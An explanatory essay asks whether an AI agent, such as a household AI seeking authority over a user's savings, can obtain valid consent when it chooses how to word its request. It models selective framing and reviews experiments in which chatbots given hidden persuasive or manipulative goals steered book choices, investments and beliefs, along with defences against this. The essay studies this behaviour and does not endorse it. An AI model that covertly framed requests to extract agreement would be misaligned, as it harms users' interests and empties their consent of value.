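# When consent to an AI is valid, if the AI can shape the answer it gets

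## What does consent do, and when is it valid?

Consent is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person giving it. A patient consents to an operation, a homeowner to a visitor, a customer to a company's use of her data. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers broadly agree that consent is valid only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, agrees freely and is able to make the decision.

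The requirements for valid consent developed around people who ask for it, such as surgeons, researchers and sellers. AI systems can now ask for permission too, for instance before they send a message, spend money or open a file on someone's behalf. Requiring them to act only with the person's consent seems sensible, but the system that needs consent also words the question, chooses which facts to present and may be able to predict the answer. Whether the rule can still guide such a system depends on what consent does and which ways of obtaining it make it invalid.

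### A power to release others from duties

*Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Richard Pettigrew, Blog of the APA, 2026) opens with two cases. A guest admires an ornament, the host offers it as a gift, and the guest takes it home. A seriously ill patient chooses an experimental operation that might cure or kill her, signs the form, and the surgeon operates. Neither the guest nor the surgeon seems to do anything wrong, but without the offer and the signature, the same acts would be theft and assault. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Heidi Hurd (1996) describes people as moral magicians who can turn a trespass into a dinner party by deciding to.

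Other people owe each of us standing duties to keep off our bodies and property and out of our private information. Each duty corresponds to a right, and the person who holds the right can waive it by consenting. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) gives the example of a friend who asks to borrow a car to catch a flight. If the owner says yes, the friend no longer has a duty not to take the car, but everyone else still does. Philosophers call this a normative power, an ability to change what others may do simply by exercising one's will, as people also do when they promise or command.

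Rights would serve us poorly without the power to consent. Healey (2022) points out in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* that they would keep out the dentist and the friend who wants a hug along with the assailant. Healey also distinguishes control over what other people do from control over whether they wrong us by doing it. For example, a homeowner can use a lock to control who enters, but must consent for someone who enters to be a guest rather than a trespasser.

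### The yes and the permission

A consent token is an act of agreeing, such as a nod, a signature or a click, whether or not it gives anyone permission. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in the chapter *Autonomy* of their bioethics textbook, observe that a nod can serve as well as a signature if everyone involved understands it. A patient who signs a consent form believing it is a petition has not given permission. Neither has a patient who signs because her family has threatened to cut her off, and a surgeon who knows of the threat would be wrong to operate.

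It is easy to confuse whether consent is valid with whether the person chose well, or whether the recipient, the party who acts on the consent, is blameless. Someone can validly consent to a lip piercing and regret it for years, and a deceived patient's consent is invalid even if the treatment was the best thing for him. A nurse who innocently but wrongly believes that his patient understood the form may be blameless, even though she never gave permission.

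Philosophers disagree about what consenting is. On the mental-state view, which Hurd defends, a person consents by an inward act of will, and saying yes only reports it. On the behavioural view, the person must also communicate it, or at least try to. To test the difference, Renzo imagines a parent who sees, on a security camera, an estranged son about to take money from the car. The parent cannot reach him but does not want him to become a thief, and so silently waives the claim to the money. Renzo thinks this is consent, though he grants that others will see only forgiveness. The dispute matters less for an asker that has only the outward sign to go on, because on either view a click with no intention behind it gives no permission.

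### Three conditions

The best-known statement of what valid consent requires is the first principle of *The Nuremberg Code*. The code is a set of ten principles for research on human beings, which a military tribunal at Nuremberg included in its August 1947 verdict on Nazi doctors who had experimented on people. The judges called the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, be free to choose without force, fraud, deceit or duress, and know and comprehend enough to make "an understanding and enlightened decision".

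Those demands survive in modern form as three conditions: competence (the person is able to understand, weigh and make this decision), voluntariness (the decision is free enough from control by others) and information (someone has told the person what she is agreeing to, and she understands it). Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, names the same three. Other lists are longer. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), added that the person must intend to consent and that no one can give binding consent to certain things.

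DeGrazia and Millum supply a plain case for each condition:

- **Information.** Diego has a sore neck, and an osteopath offers to twist it. She knows that the twist goes past the safe range of motion and keeps quiet about it. Diego is a capable adult and nobody has threatened him, but his yes does not permit what she does.
- **Voluntariness.** A woman agrees to a medical procedure because her husband wants her to have it and she is afraid of what he will do otherwise. She may understand the procedure perfectly.
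- **Competence.** A woman with moderate dementia has breast cancer and several possible treatments. Her doctor can explain them honestly and nobody need press her, but thirty seconds later she cannot recall what the doctor told her.

The conditions for valid consent are harder to separate than the cases suggest. DeGrazia and Millum argue that Diego's consent to the osteopath is invalid because she used knowledge he lacked to control his decision. They find nothing wrong with his consent if an ignorant friend gives his neck the same twist, even though he understands no more than before. On this account, a failure of disclosure is also a failure of voluntariness, and the Nuremberg judges likewise listed fraud and deceit among the threats to free choice. Many other writers think that disclosure matters because comprehension does. They can point to a duty that Nir Eyal describes in the Stanford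 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, which is to explain a serious risk again when a patient has plainly misunderstood it, however good the first explanation was. The disagreement matters for any recipient of consent that knows far more than the person it is asking.

*The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) presents the philosophical account that has most shaped modern medical ethics. It starts from the act of consenting rather than a list of conditions, and defines informed consent as an *autonomous authorization*. A person gives one when she intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Authorization is an important part of this definition because a patient who goes along with a doctor's orders may merely assent, as a schoolchild submits to a principal's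 spanking without giving permission for it. To authorize is to use one's own right to give another person the right to act, and to take on some responsibility for what follows.

Faden and Beauchamp distinguished this sense from a second, institutional one, in which an informed consent is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or a legal system. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol gives a kidney to her injured twin, after long thought and detailed discussion, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has autonomously authorized the operation, but her consent is not legally valid. The opposite failure, in which the paperwork meets every rule but the patient has authorized nothing, is probably more common. Health workers used to call getting a patient's signature "consenting the patient".

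### Four ways to get a yes

Most people who ask for consent want to get it, and they have several ways to improve their chances. A cardiologist, for instance, may want a patient with chest pain to agree to angioplasty, a procedure that widens a narrowed artery.

She might lay out the evidence for the procedure and for the alternatives, describe the risks and answer his questions until he is convinced. This is *rational persuasion*, which means influencing a person by giving him reasons and evidence to assess. Hardly anyone thinks it harms consent, and DeGrazia and Millum think it may strengthen a person's ability to decide for himself.

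A doctor might try to influence a patient's choice through her wording. "Ninety-nine percent of patients have no complications" and "one in a hundred has complications" mean the same thing. DeGrazia and Millum describe an experiment in which patients in a clinic waiting room watched one of two videos about angioplasty, each ending with a version of one of these sentences. When the procedure was only to relieve chest pain, significantly more of those who heard the reassuring version said they would agree to it. Such wording is a *nudge*, a change that predictably alters what people choose without removing an option or greatly changing what any option costs.

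A doctor might sigh and tell her patient how bad she would feel if he turned down her advice after all the time she has given him, and he might sign the consent form out of guilt. She has told no lie and made no threat, but this is *manipulation*, influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people commonly think wrong because it tricks, pressures or bypasses a person's judgement. Philosophers have not agreed on a more exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that defining manipulation as hidden influence leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard not to notice, while defining it as pressure leaves out tricks that go unnoticed.

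Finally, she might threaten to stop prescribing a medicine he is entitled to unless he agrees. That is *coercion*, which means getting someone to comply through a serious and illegitimate threat. If she tells him truthfully that he will die without an operation, she is not coercing him, even if the warning frightens him. DeGrazia and Millum distinguish the two by whether the speaker proposes to leave the person worse off than he *should* be, and a surgeon who reports a danger she did not create is not proposing that.

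Persuasion leaves consent standing and serious coercion destroys it. The trouble is in between, and even the border between nudges and manipulation is uncertain. DeGrazia and Millum count a framing like the cardiologist's as manipulative insofar as it leads the patient to give the risk too much or too little weight. Control also comes in degrees, whereas consent is either valid or not, so somebody has to judge where the threshold lies. (Rival theories of voluntariness put it in different places.)

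DeGrazia and Millum reject the view, widely held among medical ethicists, that manipulation undermines consent. They describe a cancer patient who has refused chemotherapy because of its side effects. His doctors have given him all the facts, so they send in a young colleague who reminds him of the daughter he never had. She laughs at his jokes and scolds him a little, and he agrees in order to please her. DeGrazia and Millum regard this as a wrong, though one that the benefit to him may outweigh. They think his consent is valid because he still had good options, all the information and the ability to use it. The example is persuasive partly because chemotherapy is good for him. If she had charmed him into joining a trial that served only the hospital's research, it would be harder to feel sure that he had authorized it. And if DeGrazia and Millum are right, a rule that requires only valid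 consent will permit a good deal of manipulation, and any objection to it will have to rest on another rule.

### Evidence and authority

When a person says yes, she gives evidence of what she wants and exercises authority over something that is hers to decide. One occurs without the other only in unusual cases.

*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll 2012) compares two patients who need a feeding tube and refuse it. Bob has had a stroke but understands that the surgery has small risks and large benefits, and he does not think it is worth having. Carl is confused about where he is and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. Bob's refusal settles the matter. It works like an order, so it excludes the doctor's view of what is good for him from the decision rather than being weighed against it. Carl cannot give such an order. His surrogate may still decide against the tube because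 he so clearly does not want it, but only on the ground that forcing it on him would be bad for him overall.

Groll contrasts an order like Bob's with a claim about what is true. The more independent evidence there is that a claim is false, the less reason anyone has to believe the person who makes it. Bob's authority to give the order does not weaken with evidence that following it will do him no good, so it makes sense to tell him, "This will do you no good, but it is your decision."

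A more reliable source could therefore replace consent as evidence of what is good for a patient, but not as an exercise of her authority. One argument for asking patients, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, is that people are usually the best judges of their own good. Eyal raises the possibility that patients will refuse treatments that highly reliable algorithms predict they would be glad to have had. If a patient's answer were only evidence, the algorithm might make asking her unnecessary. But if her answer is also an exercise of authority, accurately predicting that she would say yes does not give doctors permission, because she has not yet decided.

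Influence can damage the two jobs separately. A leading question makes the answer poor evidence of what the person wanted beforehand, even if the asker meant no harm. Whether it also undermines her authority depends on whether the decision was still hers, and people are entitled to make bad decisions. To respect that authority, the recipient has to treat the answer as a limit on what it may do. Healey imagines people who keep others out with weapons and elaborate security systems. They would have all the control they could want over what happens to them, but something would still be wrong between them and anyone who stayed away only because of the alarm.

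### What valid consent leaves open

If consent is valid, the act does not wrong the consenter in the way it otherwise would have. The act may still be wrong on other grounds. An owner who lends his car for an unimportant trip waives his own claim to it, but the loan may leave his family without transport for days. Terms can also be unfair even when nobody has lied or made threats. DeGrazia and Millum describe researchers who infect volunteers with malaria and cut the payment because the local unemployed will accept almost anything. If this is wrong, it is because it exploits the volunteers.

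The Nuremberg judges also required more than consent. *The Nuremberg Code* forbids risks out of proportion to the humanitarian importance of the problem, and nearly all experiments that researchers have prior reason to think will cause death or disabling injury. A subject may end the experiment when he feels unable to go on, and the scientist must end it if injury seems likely, even if the subject has not asked.

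## What changes when the one asking can choose how to ask?

Ines has a household AI that pays her bills and reads her bank statements. It now asks for permission to move her savings between accounts and investment funds without checking with her each time. This might suit her, because most of her savings earn almost no interest, but it might not if she will need the money for a new roof in spring or would lie awake whenever a fund lost value.

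People already give AI systems this sort of access. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (October 2026) describes large American banks finding customers' personal AI agents working inside accounts, in many cases because the customer had shared a password. Standing authority also spares users many small requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems and tests five commercial agents, most of which relied on frequent prompts. People who face too many prompts often grant more than they should. The threats that the 21 systems guard against include hostile data, untrustworthy tools, agents that make mistakes and, in one case, the company behind the agent. None of the threats listed is a competent agent whose task goes better if the user says yes.

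Ines's AI is such an agent, although it has no ill will and earns no commission. Its instructions are to get a good return on her savings and to act only with her consent. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *User maximization* (2016) warns that a designer who tells an AI to maximise a quantity that depends partly on the user's responses has told it to optimise the user. For example, an AI that maximises its chance of carrying out its instructions has a reason to get the user to give it easier ones. In Ines's case, a yes raises the expected return, so finding the words that will get a yes is part of the AI's task unless something in the design prevents it.

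### How the AI differs from a doctor or a salesman

A doctor words the options and supplies most of the facts, and after some years of practice she can often guess what a patient will say. A salesman does the same, but focuses more on predicting the answer. An AI differs from them in degree, but its advantage is large in several respects at once.

The AI has years of Ines's spending, messages and past decisions to predict from. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) compares a salesperson, who adjusts his pitch to what he can see of a customer, with a sales robot that could, without her noticing, read her face with high-speed cameras and analyse everything she has posted in public. It adds that people expect anyone who influences them to be open to influence in return, and a robot need not be. The paper is about robots with bodies, but most of the comparison also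 applies to software.

Prediction also makes persistence unnecessary. A salesman who doesn't know which of twenty pitches will work has to try them one after another, and by the fourth the customer realizes what he is doing. An AI that can predict Ines's replies makes only the pitch that works, which looks to her like an ordinary question.

Ines also has fewer ways to check than a patient, who can get a second opinion. She might well ask her household AI about a salesman's offer, but here the AI is making the offer. And she can't count on being able to undo the decision later. *Contracts with Framing*, by Salant and Siegel, models a seller who picks the most profitable framing, but the effect wears off and buyers who overpaid return the product. Ines can revoke the AI's authority, but that won't bring back money it has already lost in a falling fund.

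### A model of the choice

A *presentation* is one way of putting the request, including its wording, order, timing, emphasis and choice of facts. Let F be the set of presentations the AI can choose from, all of them truthful and free of threats. The AI might open with the interest Ines is losing or with her right to cancel, and it might ask on Sunday morning or just after a disappointing bank statement. Five openings and four times to ask already make twenty presentations. The AI chooses a presentation f from F, and c(f) is the answer Ines would give to it.

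The notation comes from *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008), which studies choices that depend on how someone presents the options. Its frames include only details that shouldn't affect a rational person's choice, such as the order of names on a ballot. F is wider here because presentations may also differ in which true facts they mention, and those facts may be good reasons for the choice.

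Suppose that the plan does not suit Ines, and that each of the 20 presentations has an independent 10% chance of getting a yes from her. The chance that all 20 would fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In the other 88% of cases, at least one would work, and an AI that predicts her perfectly will use it. The rule "act only with consent" would stop the plan nine times in ten if the AI had to use one fixed presentation, but it stops the plan only about one time in eight when the AI can choose freely among the 20.

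Researchers have already built roughly this kind of selector for political argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), they trained a model on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict which reply would persuade. At each turn, the model picked the reply it rated most persuasive from 12 or 20 candidates.

### What the yes is worth as evidence

Suppose an observer, perhaps Ines's daughter or an auditor, sees only Ines's answer and starts out 50% confident that the plan suits Ines. Suppose also that, under one fixed presentation, the probability that Ines says yes is 0.8 if the plan suits her and 0.1 if it doesn't. A yes is then eight times as likely if the plan suits her as if it doesn't, so hearing one should raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 89%.

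If the AI chooses among 20 presentations with perfect prediction, a suitable plan gets a yes almost without fail (the probability is 1 − 0.2²⁰). An unsuitable plan gets one 88% of the time. The ratio falls from 8 to about 1.14, and a yes raises the observer's confidence to only 53%. Much of the loss comes from the first few alternatives:

| Presentations to choose from | Yes if the plan suits her | Yes if it does not | Ratio | Confidence after a yes |
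|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| 2 | 96% | 19% | 5.1 | 83% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 41% | 2.4 | 71% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 65% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 88% | 1.14 | 53% |

The AI itself loses no information, because it has all 20 predictions. On average, 16 of them will be yes if the plan suits Ines and two will be yes if it does not, so the AI can almost always tell whether the plan suits her before asking. It could therefore have excellent evidence that the plan is wrong for her and still get her signature.

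Treating a person's answers to different presentations as independent probably overstates the effect of letting the AI choose how to ask. Someone who hates financial risk, for example, will probably refuse however the AI asks. Suppose half the people in Ines's position would give the same answer to every presentation, while the other half behave as before. A yes then raises the observer's confidence to 65%. If four in five would give the same answer throughout, it rises to 77%, and if everyone would, it returns to 89%. Poor prediction also shrinks the effect, since an AI that cannot tell which presentation will work might as well pick one at random. Experiments are needed to measure how much presentation changes real answers, though *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives some reason not to assume that the effect is small.

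If Ines knows that the AI chooses which facts to give her, she could also protect herself by treating whatever it leaves out as probably bad news. Economists have studied how well this works. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), the sender may make only statements that the receiver can verify, but some of the truth may still stay hidden when the receiver has only a few possible actions. For example, a seller of good products may not mind if buyers confuse him with somewhat worse sellers, as long as they still buy from him. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) considers a receiver who cannot tell how much data the sender has or whether he left some out. Roughly, the sender does best by claiming that things are somewhat better than they are and selecting data that look just as they would if the claim were true. Having more data to choose from helps him even if he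 learns nothing from it, and Ines's AI has a great deal of data.

Suspicion can hurt the sender too. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), a sender announces one experiment and can then privately run others, revealing only the results he likes. If the receiver is unsure enough how many experiments the sender can run, and the sender would gain by picking among them, the sender does worse than if he could commit to the first. Similarly, Ines may turn down a good plan from an honest household AI because she can't know how it chose its words.

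### Does the authority go too?

The model shows how a yes can lose its value as evidence, but the yes does not automatically lose its authority too. If a man lends his car to anyone who asks, his yes is almost no evidence about whether the loan is good for him, but it still gives the borrower permission to take the car. In *Autonomy*, DeGrazia and Millum quote the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that self-rule must include "a right to err", so Ines can give the AI authority over her savings even if that is a mistake.

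But the car owner would have said yes however anyone asked, whereas Ines said yes because the AI found one of the few presentations that would get that answer. Suppose the AI had picked a presentation at random and happened to get the same one. She would have heard the same words and given the same reply, but the AI would not have settled her reply in advance. If selection damages her authority, the most likely reason is the AI's control over her decision, not the weak evidence that results from that control. The problem would then concern the voluntariness condition.

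The AI's control over how it asks may not be enough to make Ines's consent invalid. If a friend waits until a car's owner is in a good mood before asking to borrow it, nobody thinks he has stolen the car. Philosophers disagree about how much harm framing does. Chwang argues that it is no worse than ignorance and that removing the bias can cure it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eyal describes a view on which the quality of the choice matters less than whether the person had the opportunity to choose well. An AI that never mentions that funds can lose value has denied Ines that opportunity. The case is much harder to judge if the AI mentions the risk in its last sentence, late in the evening.

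Ines's refusals are harder to invalidate than her consent. Eyal notes that a patient's refusal of an intervention in her body often still counts when she lacks the information or capacity to consent to it. If that holds for savings as well, an AI that steered Ines into refusing would still have to leave her money alone.

### The challenge to a consent rule

The difficulty for a rule such as "move her savings only with her consent" can be set out as an argument:

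1. The AI may put its request in any of the permitted presentations.
2. For many plans, including some that do not suit Ines, at least one permitted presentation would get a yes, and the AI can find it.
3. If every yes to a permitted presentation counts as valid consent, the rule does not stop the AI from carrying out those plans.
4. So the rule constrains the AI in these cases only if it rules out some ways of getting a yes.
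5. Ruling them out requires a standard of *legitimate influence*, meaning influence on a decision that leaves the resulting consent valid.
6. So a consent rule cannot constrain the AI in these cases without a standard of legitimate influence.

The definition of F already includes a minimal standard of this kind, the ban on lies and threats. Proposals to build AI around consent tend to include a more demanding one. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) wants software agents to get consent from the people their actions affect, such as the friends in a photograph that an agent is about to post. His criteria require that nobody coerces the person, and that whoever receives the consent neither subjugates nor misleads her. To apply them to Ines, a designer would have to decide whether opening with the lost interest and leaving the risk until last misleads her.

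The second premise is the most vulnerable to contrary evidence. If people's answers hardly vary with the presentation, or if AI systems predict them badly, the consent rule still mostly holds. But the premise doesn't require a figure anywhere near 88%, because an AI that asks for many permissions could obtain quite a few unsuitable ones even if choosing how to ask worked only occasionally.

Someone could also accept the first three premises and find no problem in them. On this view, Ines has given permission because she heard only true things and could have refused, and the consent rule requires nothing more. If the plan is bad for her, the AI needs a second rule about looking after her interests. This position is consistent, but it moves most of the protection from the consent rule to the second one, which must then specify when the AI may override what Ines has agreed to or decline to act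 on it.

The fifth premise can be challenged in two ways. First, a designer might try to avoid needing a standard by fixing the wording in advance or having someone else ask, but whoever sets up the procedure still has to choose the wording. Second, the standard might be purely factual, with no judgement about which influences are fair. Salant and Rubinstein rank one option above another only if the person would choose it in every frame. By analogy, a yes from Ines might count only if she would have given it to every permitted presentation. In the model with 20 independent answers, that test would almost never let an unsuitable plan through, but it would also reject nearly 99% of the suitable ones. A looser test would need a threshold that someone would have to justify.

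People who work on these systems do not agree on a standard either. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023) asked experts whether voice assistants should nudge users towards apps that request fewer permissions. The idea was unpopular, even though it would have protected users' privacy. One expert objected that nudging "bypasses the user's capacity as a rational agent", and another that the same method could push people into accepting dangerous apps. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews attempts to define manipulation precisely enough to build into an AI, and guesses that no such definition exists. If that is right, the argument still stands, but a designer who relies on a consent rule needs a standard that nobody can define that precisely.

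## How far can current AI systems move what people agree to?

The argument against a bare consent rule depends on people's answers varying with how an AI makes its request. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much answers vary, but nearly all of them concern purchases, opinions or hypothetical decisions rather than consent.

### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two randomized experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as "sponsored", so these suited readers no better than the others, and someone choosing blindly would have picked one about 20% of the time.

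About 400 participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The rest, in four groups of about the same size, talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one group, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In the other three, the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three groups also got a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent.

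| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| The same, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

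(The detection score is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were, counting zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.)

Swapping the search page for a chatbot made little difference by itself. Most of the effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they did so. Only 22% of the people who talked to the unlabelled, unconcealed persuader reported any bias. Those who noticed it usually named the right books.

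The labels and warning lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, because the published standard errors are consistent with a reduction of around 12 points, and the labelled and unlabelled groups came from separate experiments two weeks apart. But even with a 12-point reduction, a much larger share would choose a sponsored book with the labelled chatbot than with the search page.

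The chatbots rarely relied on lies. Salvi and colleagues found that outright false claims were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. The techniques that best predicted whether someone would choose a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. The models, not the researchers, determined when these techniques were used, so the link may not be causal. If it is, an AI asking for permission might get further by making refusal sound dull or risky than by praising its own plan. Ines's AI could do this in a sentence or two about leaving her savings where they are.

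The researchers also offered participants a dollar to give up their book, once before explaining the experiment and once after. Before the explanation, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had produced genuine conviction. It seems to be weaker evidence than they suggest, because most people in every group preferred the dollar. It does show that readers the chatbot had steered were not significantly more likely than the others to give up their book.

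After the debriefing, the share of participants keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people stood by their choice even after learning that somebody had engineered it. The drop was as large among participants who had seen the warning and labels as among those who had not, which suggests that they learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

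### Manipulative techniques and changed decisions

An AI that uses manipulative techniques more often does not necessarily change what people do more often. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both in nine studies at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an initial view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards. The model had a covert goal of winning the person over to one side. In one version it was also told to use manipulative techniques, and in the other it was told not to invent facts or deceive.

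In the policy conversations, a second language model checked replies for eight techniques, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for these techniques and in 8.8% when they did not. Conversations with and without these instructions were about equally good at changing people's views on policy and getting them to sign a petition. Both did better than the cards on these measures, but neither produced significantly more donations.

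The investment task comes closest to Ines's decision. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or its local equivalent) between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their plan. Both versions of the model reversed more participants' preferences than the cards did and led more participants to stake the bonus, again with no significant difference between the versions. The manipulative instructions worked better only at strengthening views that participants already held or were neutral about.

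With supplements, the model told to manipulate reversed more preferences than the cards or the model without those instructions did. The model without those instructions strengthened people's views less than the cards did, and neither version significantly changed what people did. The cards may explain part of this, because they were one-sided in all three tasks, and the health cards, which were made to look like reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive. The experiments therefore compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading, and may understate how far either would move someone from a balanced account.

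Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also found that giving an assistant a hidden goal was enough to sway people. Their 233 participants considered imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. Each participant's assistant was neutral, had a hidden goal, or had both a hidden goal and a list of established psychological strategies.

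In the financial problems, about 60% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative assistant. With the neutral assistant, the figure was 28% in the detailed results and 36% in the paper's abstract. In the emotional problems, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the neutral one. Having a list of strategies did not raise the rate of harmful shifts in either kind of problem. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, including 87% of those who discussed financial problems with the one that had no list.

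Counting techniques is therefore a poor way to tell how far an AI is steering someone. This may be partly because the eight techniques that Akbulut and colleagues looked for do not include playing down the alternatives, which was the strongest predictor of success in the book experiment. An AI could avoid all eight and still steer people effectively. Some of the eight may also backfire. In an exploratory analysis, participants who met appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position.

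Unlike Ines's AI, all these models had instructions to persuade people. None of the experiments tested whether a model starts to steer people merely because their agreement would help it with its task.

### Advice that fits the person

An AI with years of Ines's bank statements could also adapt its argument to her. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested a modest version of this with 240 American investors. Participants ranked the shares of three unnamed drug companies, then discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance. The data supported several rankings, so moving towards the AI's view was not in itself a mistake.

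For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments around the demographic details and values they had given in a questionnaire. The researchers balanced the assigned rankings across the groups and kept the underlying evidence the same. Of those who got tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the rest, and their odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were roughly twice as high. Adapting the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality had no effect that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

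People who got the tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced, but they rated the AI as no more or less trustworthy, intelligent or correct. A company that monitored only these ratings of its AI would have missed the influence. However, tailoring did not detectably change how likely people said they were to invest in each company, so changes in their rankings of the companies may have had little effect on how much they would invest.

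According to Akbulut and colleagues, however, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that tailoring made replies only a little more persuasive, and that the amount of factual information in them mattered more. Tailoring may affect share rankings more than political views because a person's circumstances are often a good reason to choose one investment over another. A good financial adviser would also adapt advice to those circumstances, which makes it hard to judge tailoring by an AI.

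Researchers have also begun to use involuntary signals. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot argued with 24 people in virtual reality while adapting to their heart rate and pupil size. They had two of the four conversations before the experimenter told them about the sensing. The sample is too small to estimate reliably how much such signals add to a chatbot's persuasiveness.

### Helping people resist

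A "Sponsored" label shows readers which book someone is paying to promote, but not which sentences promote it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tried giving people that information during the conversation. Their 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half of them saw a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on manipulative replies, and could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim behind it.

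People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without this help, and 3.3 points with it. The help worked much better than the labels in the book experiment, although that experiment measured product choices rather than beliefs. Participants with the disclosures also rated the chatbot as much less ethical, but their intention to act on its advice fell by less. They challenged its motives in fewer than one in twenty messages, and about 40% of their messages offered no resistance.

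However, the interface only displayed the tactic that the chatbot had written down before each reply, so it did not have to detect the manipulation itself. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately about 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. So the experiment shows that accurate disclosure can protect people, but not that anyone outside the system could provide it.

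People can be trained beforehand without the cooperation of the AI that is trying to persuade them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants either watched a video on the history of AI or played through the stages of a language model's training, picking its next words and choosing between its replies. Each then interacted with an AI that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels while favouring certain ones.

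The game lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%, so if half of an untrained group would give in, about 37% of a trained group would. The evidence is weak, with a p-value of .045 and a confidence interval running from a 65% reduction to a 4% reduction. The training also didn't clearly help people tell good requests from bad ones, because trained participants were persuaded less often in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. In the hotel scenario, they rated the AI as more ethical than untrained participants did, though it was still favouring certain hotels.

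### Ordinary conversations

Experiments show what AI systems can do when researchers tell them to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers used Claude models to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages, and checked a sample of the ratings against human ratings.

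The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might distort a person's judgement or actions. The AI might encourage false beliefs, the user might hand over moral judgements to it, or the user might let it make decisions that depend on her own values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. With moderate cases included, the rate for any of the three was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in software development.

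Some conversations showed signs of actual harm, not just the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018%, the user appeared to have acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, since a person who regrets following the AI's advice may never come back to tell it. But they also include some false positives, because the classifiers made mistakes and could not know what a user's values really were.

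Users usually asked what to do or whether they were right, the AI gave a confident answer, and they accepted it. The AI was not usually pursuing a plan of its own. Some users told it things like "you know better than me". An AI that needed permission from such a person would hardly have to persuade them, and a search for manipulative techniques in its request would find nothing.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs, often by expressing regret, of having acted or made judgements against their own values. But it was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and many of them did not recognise what had gone wrong.

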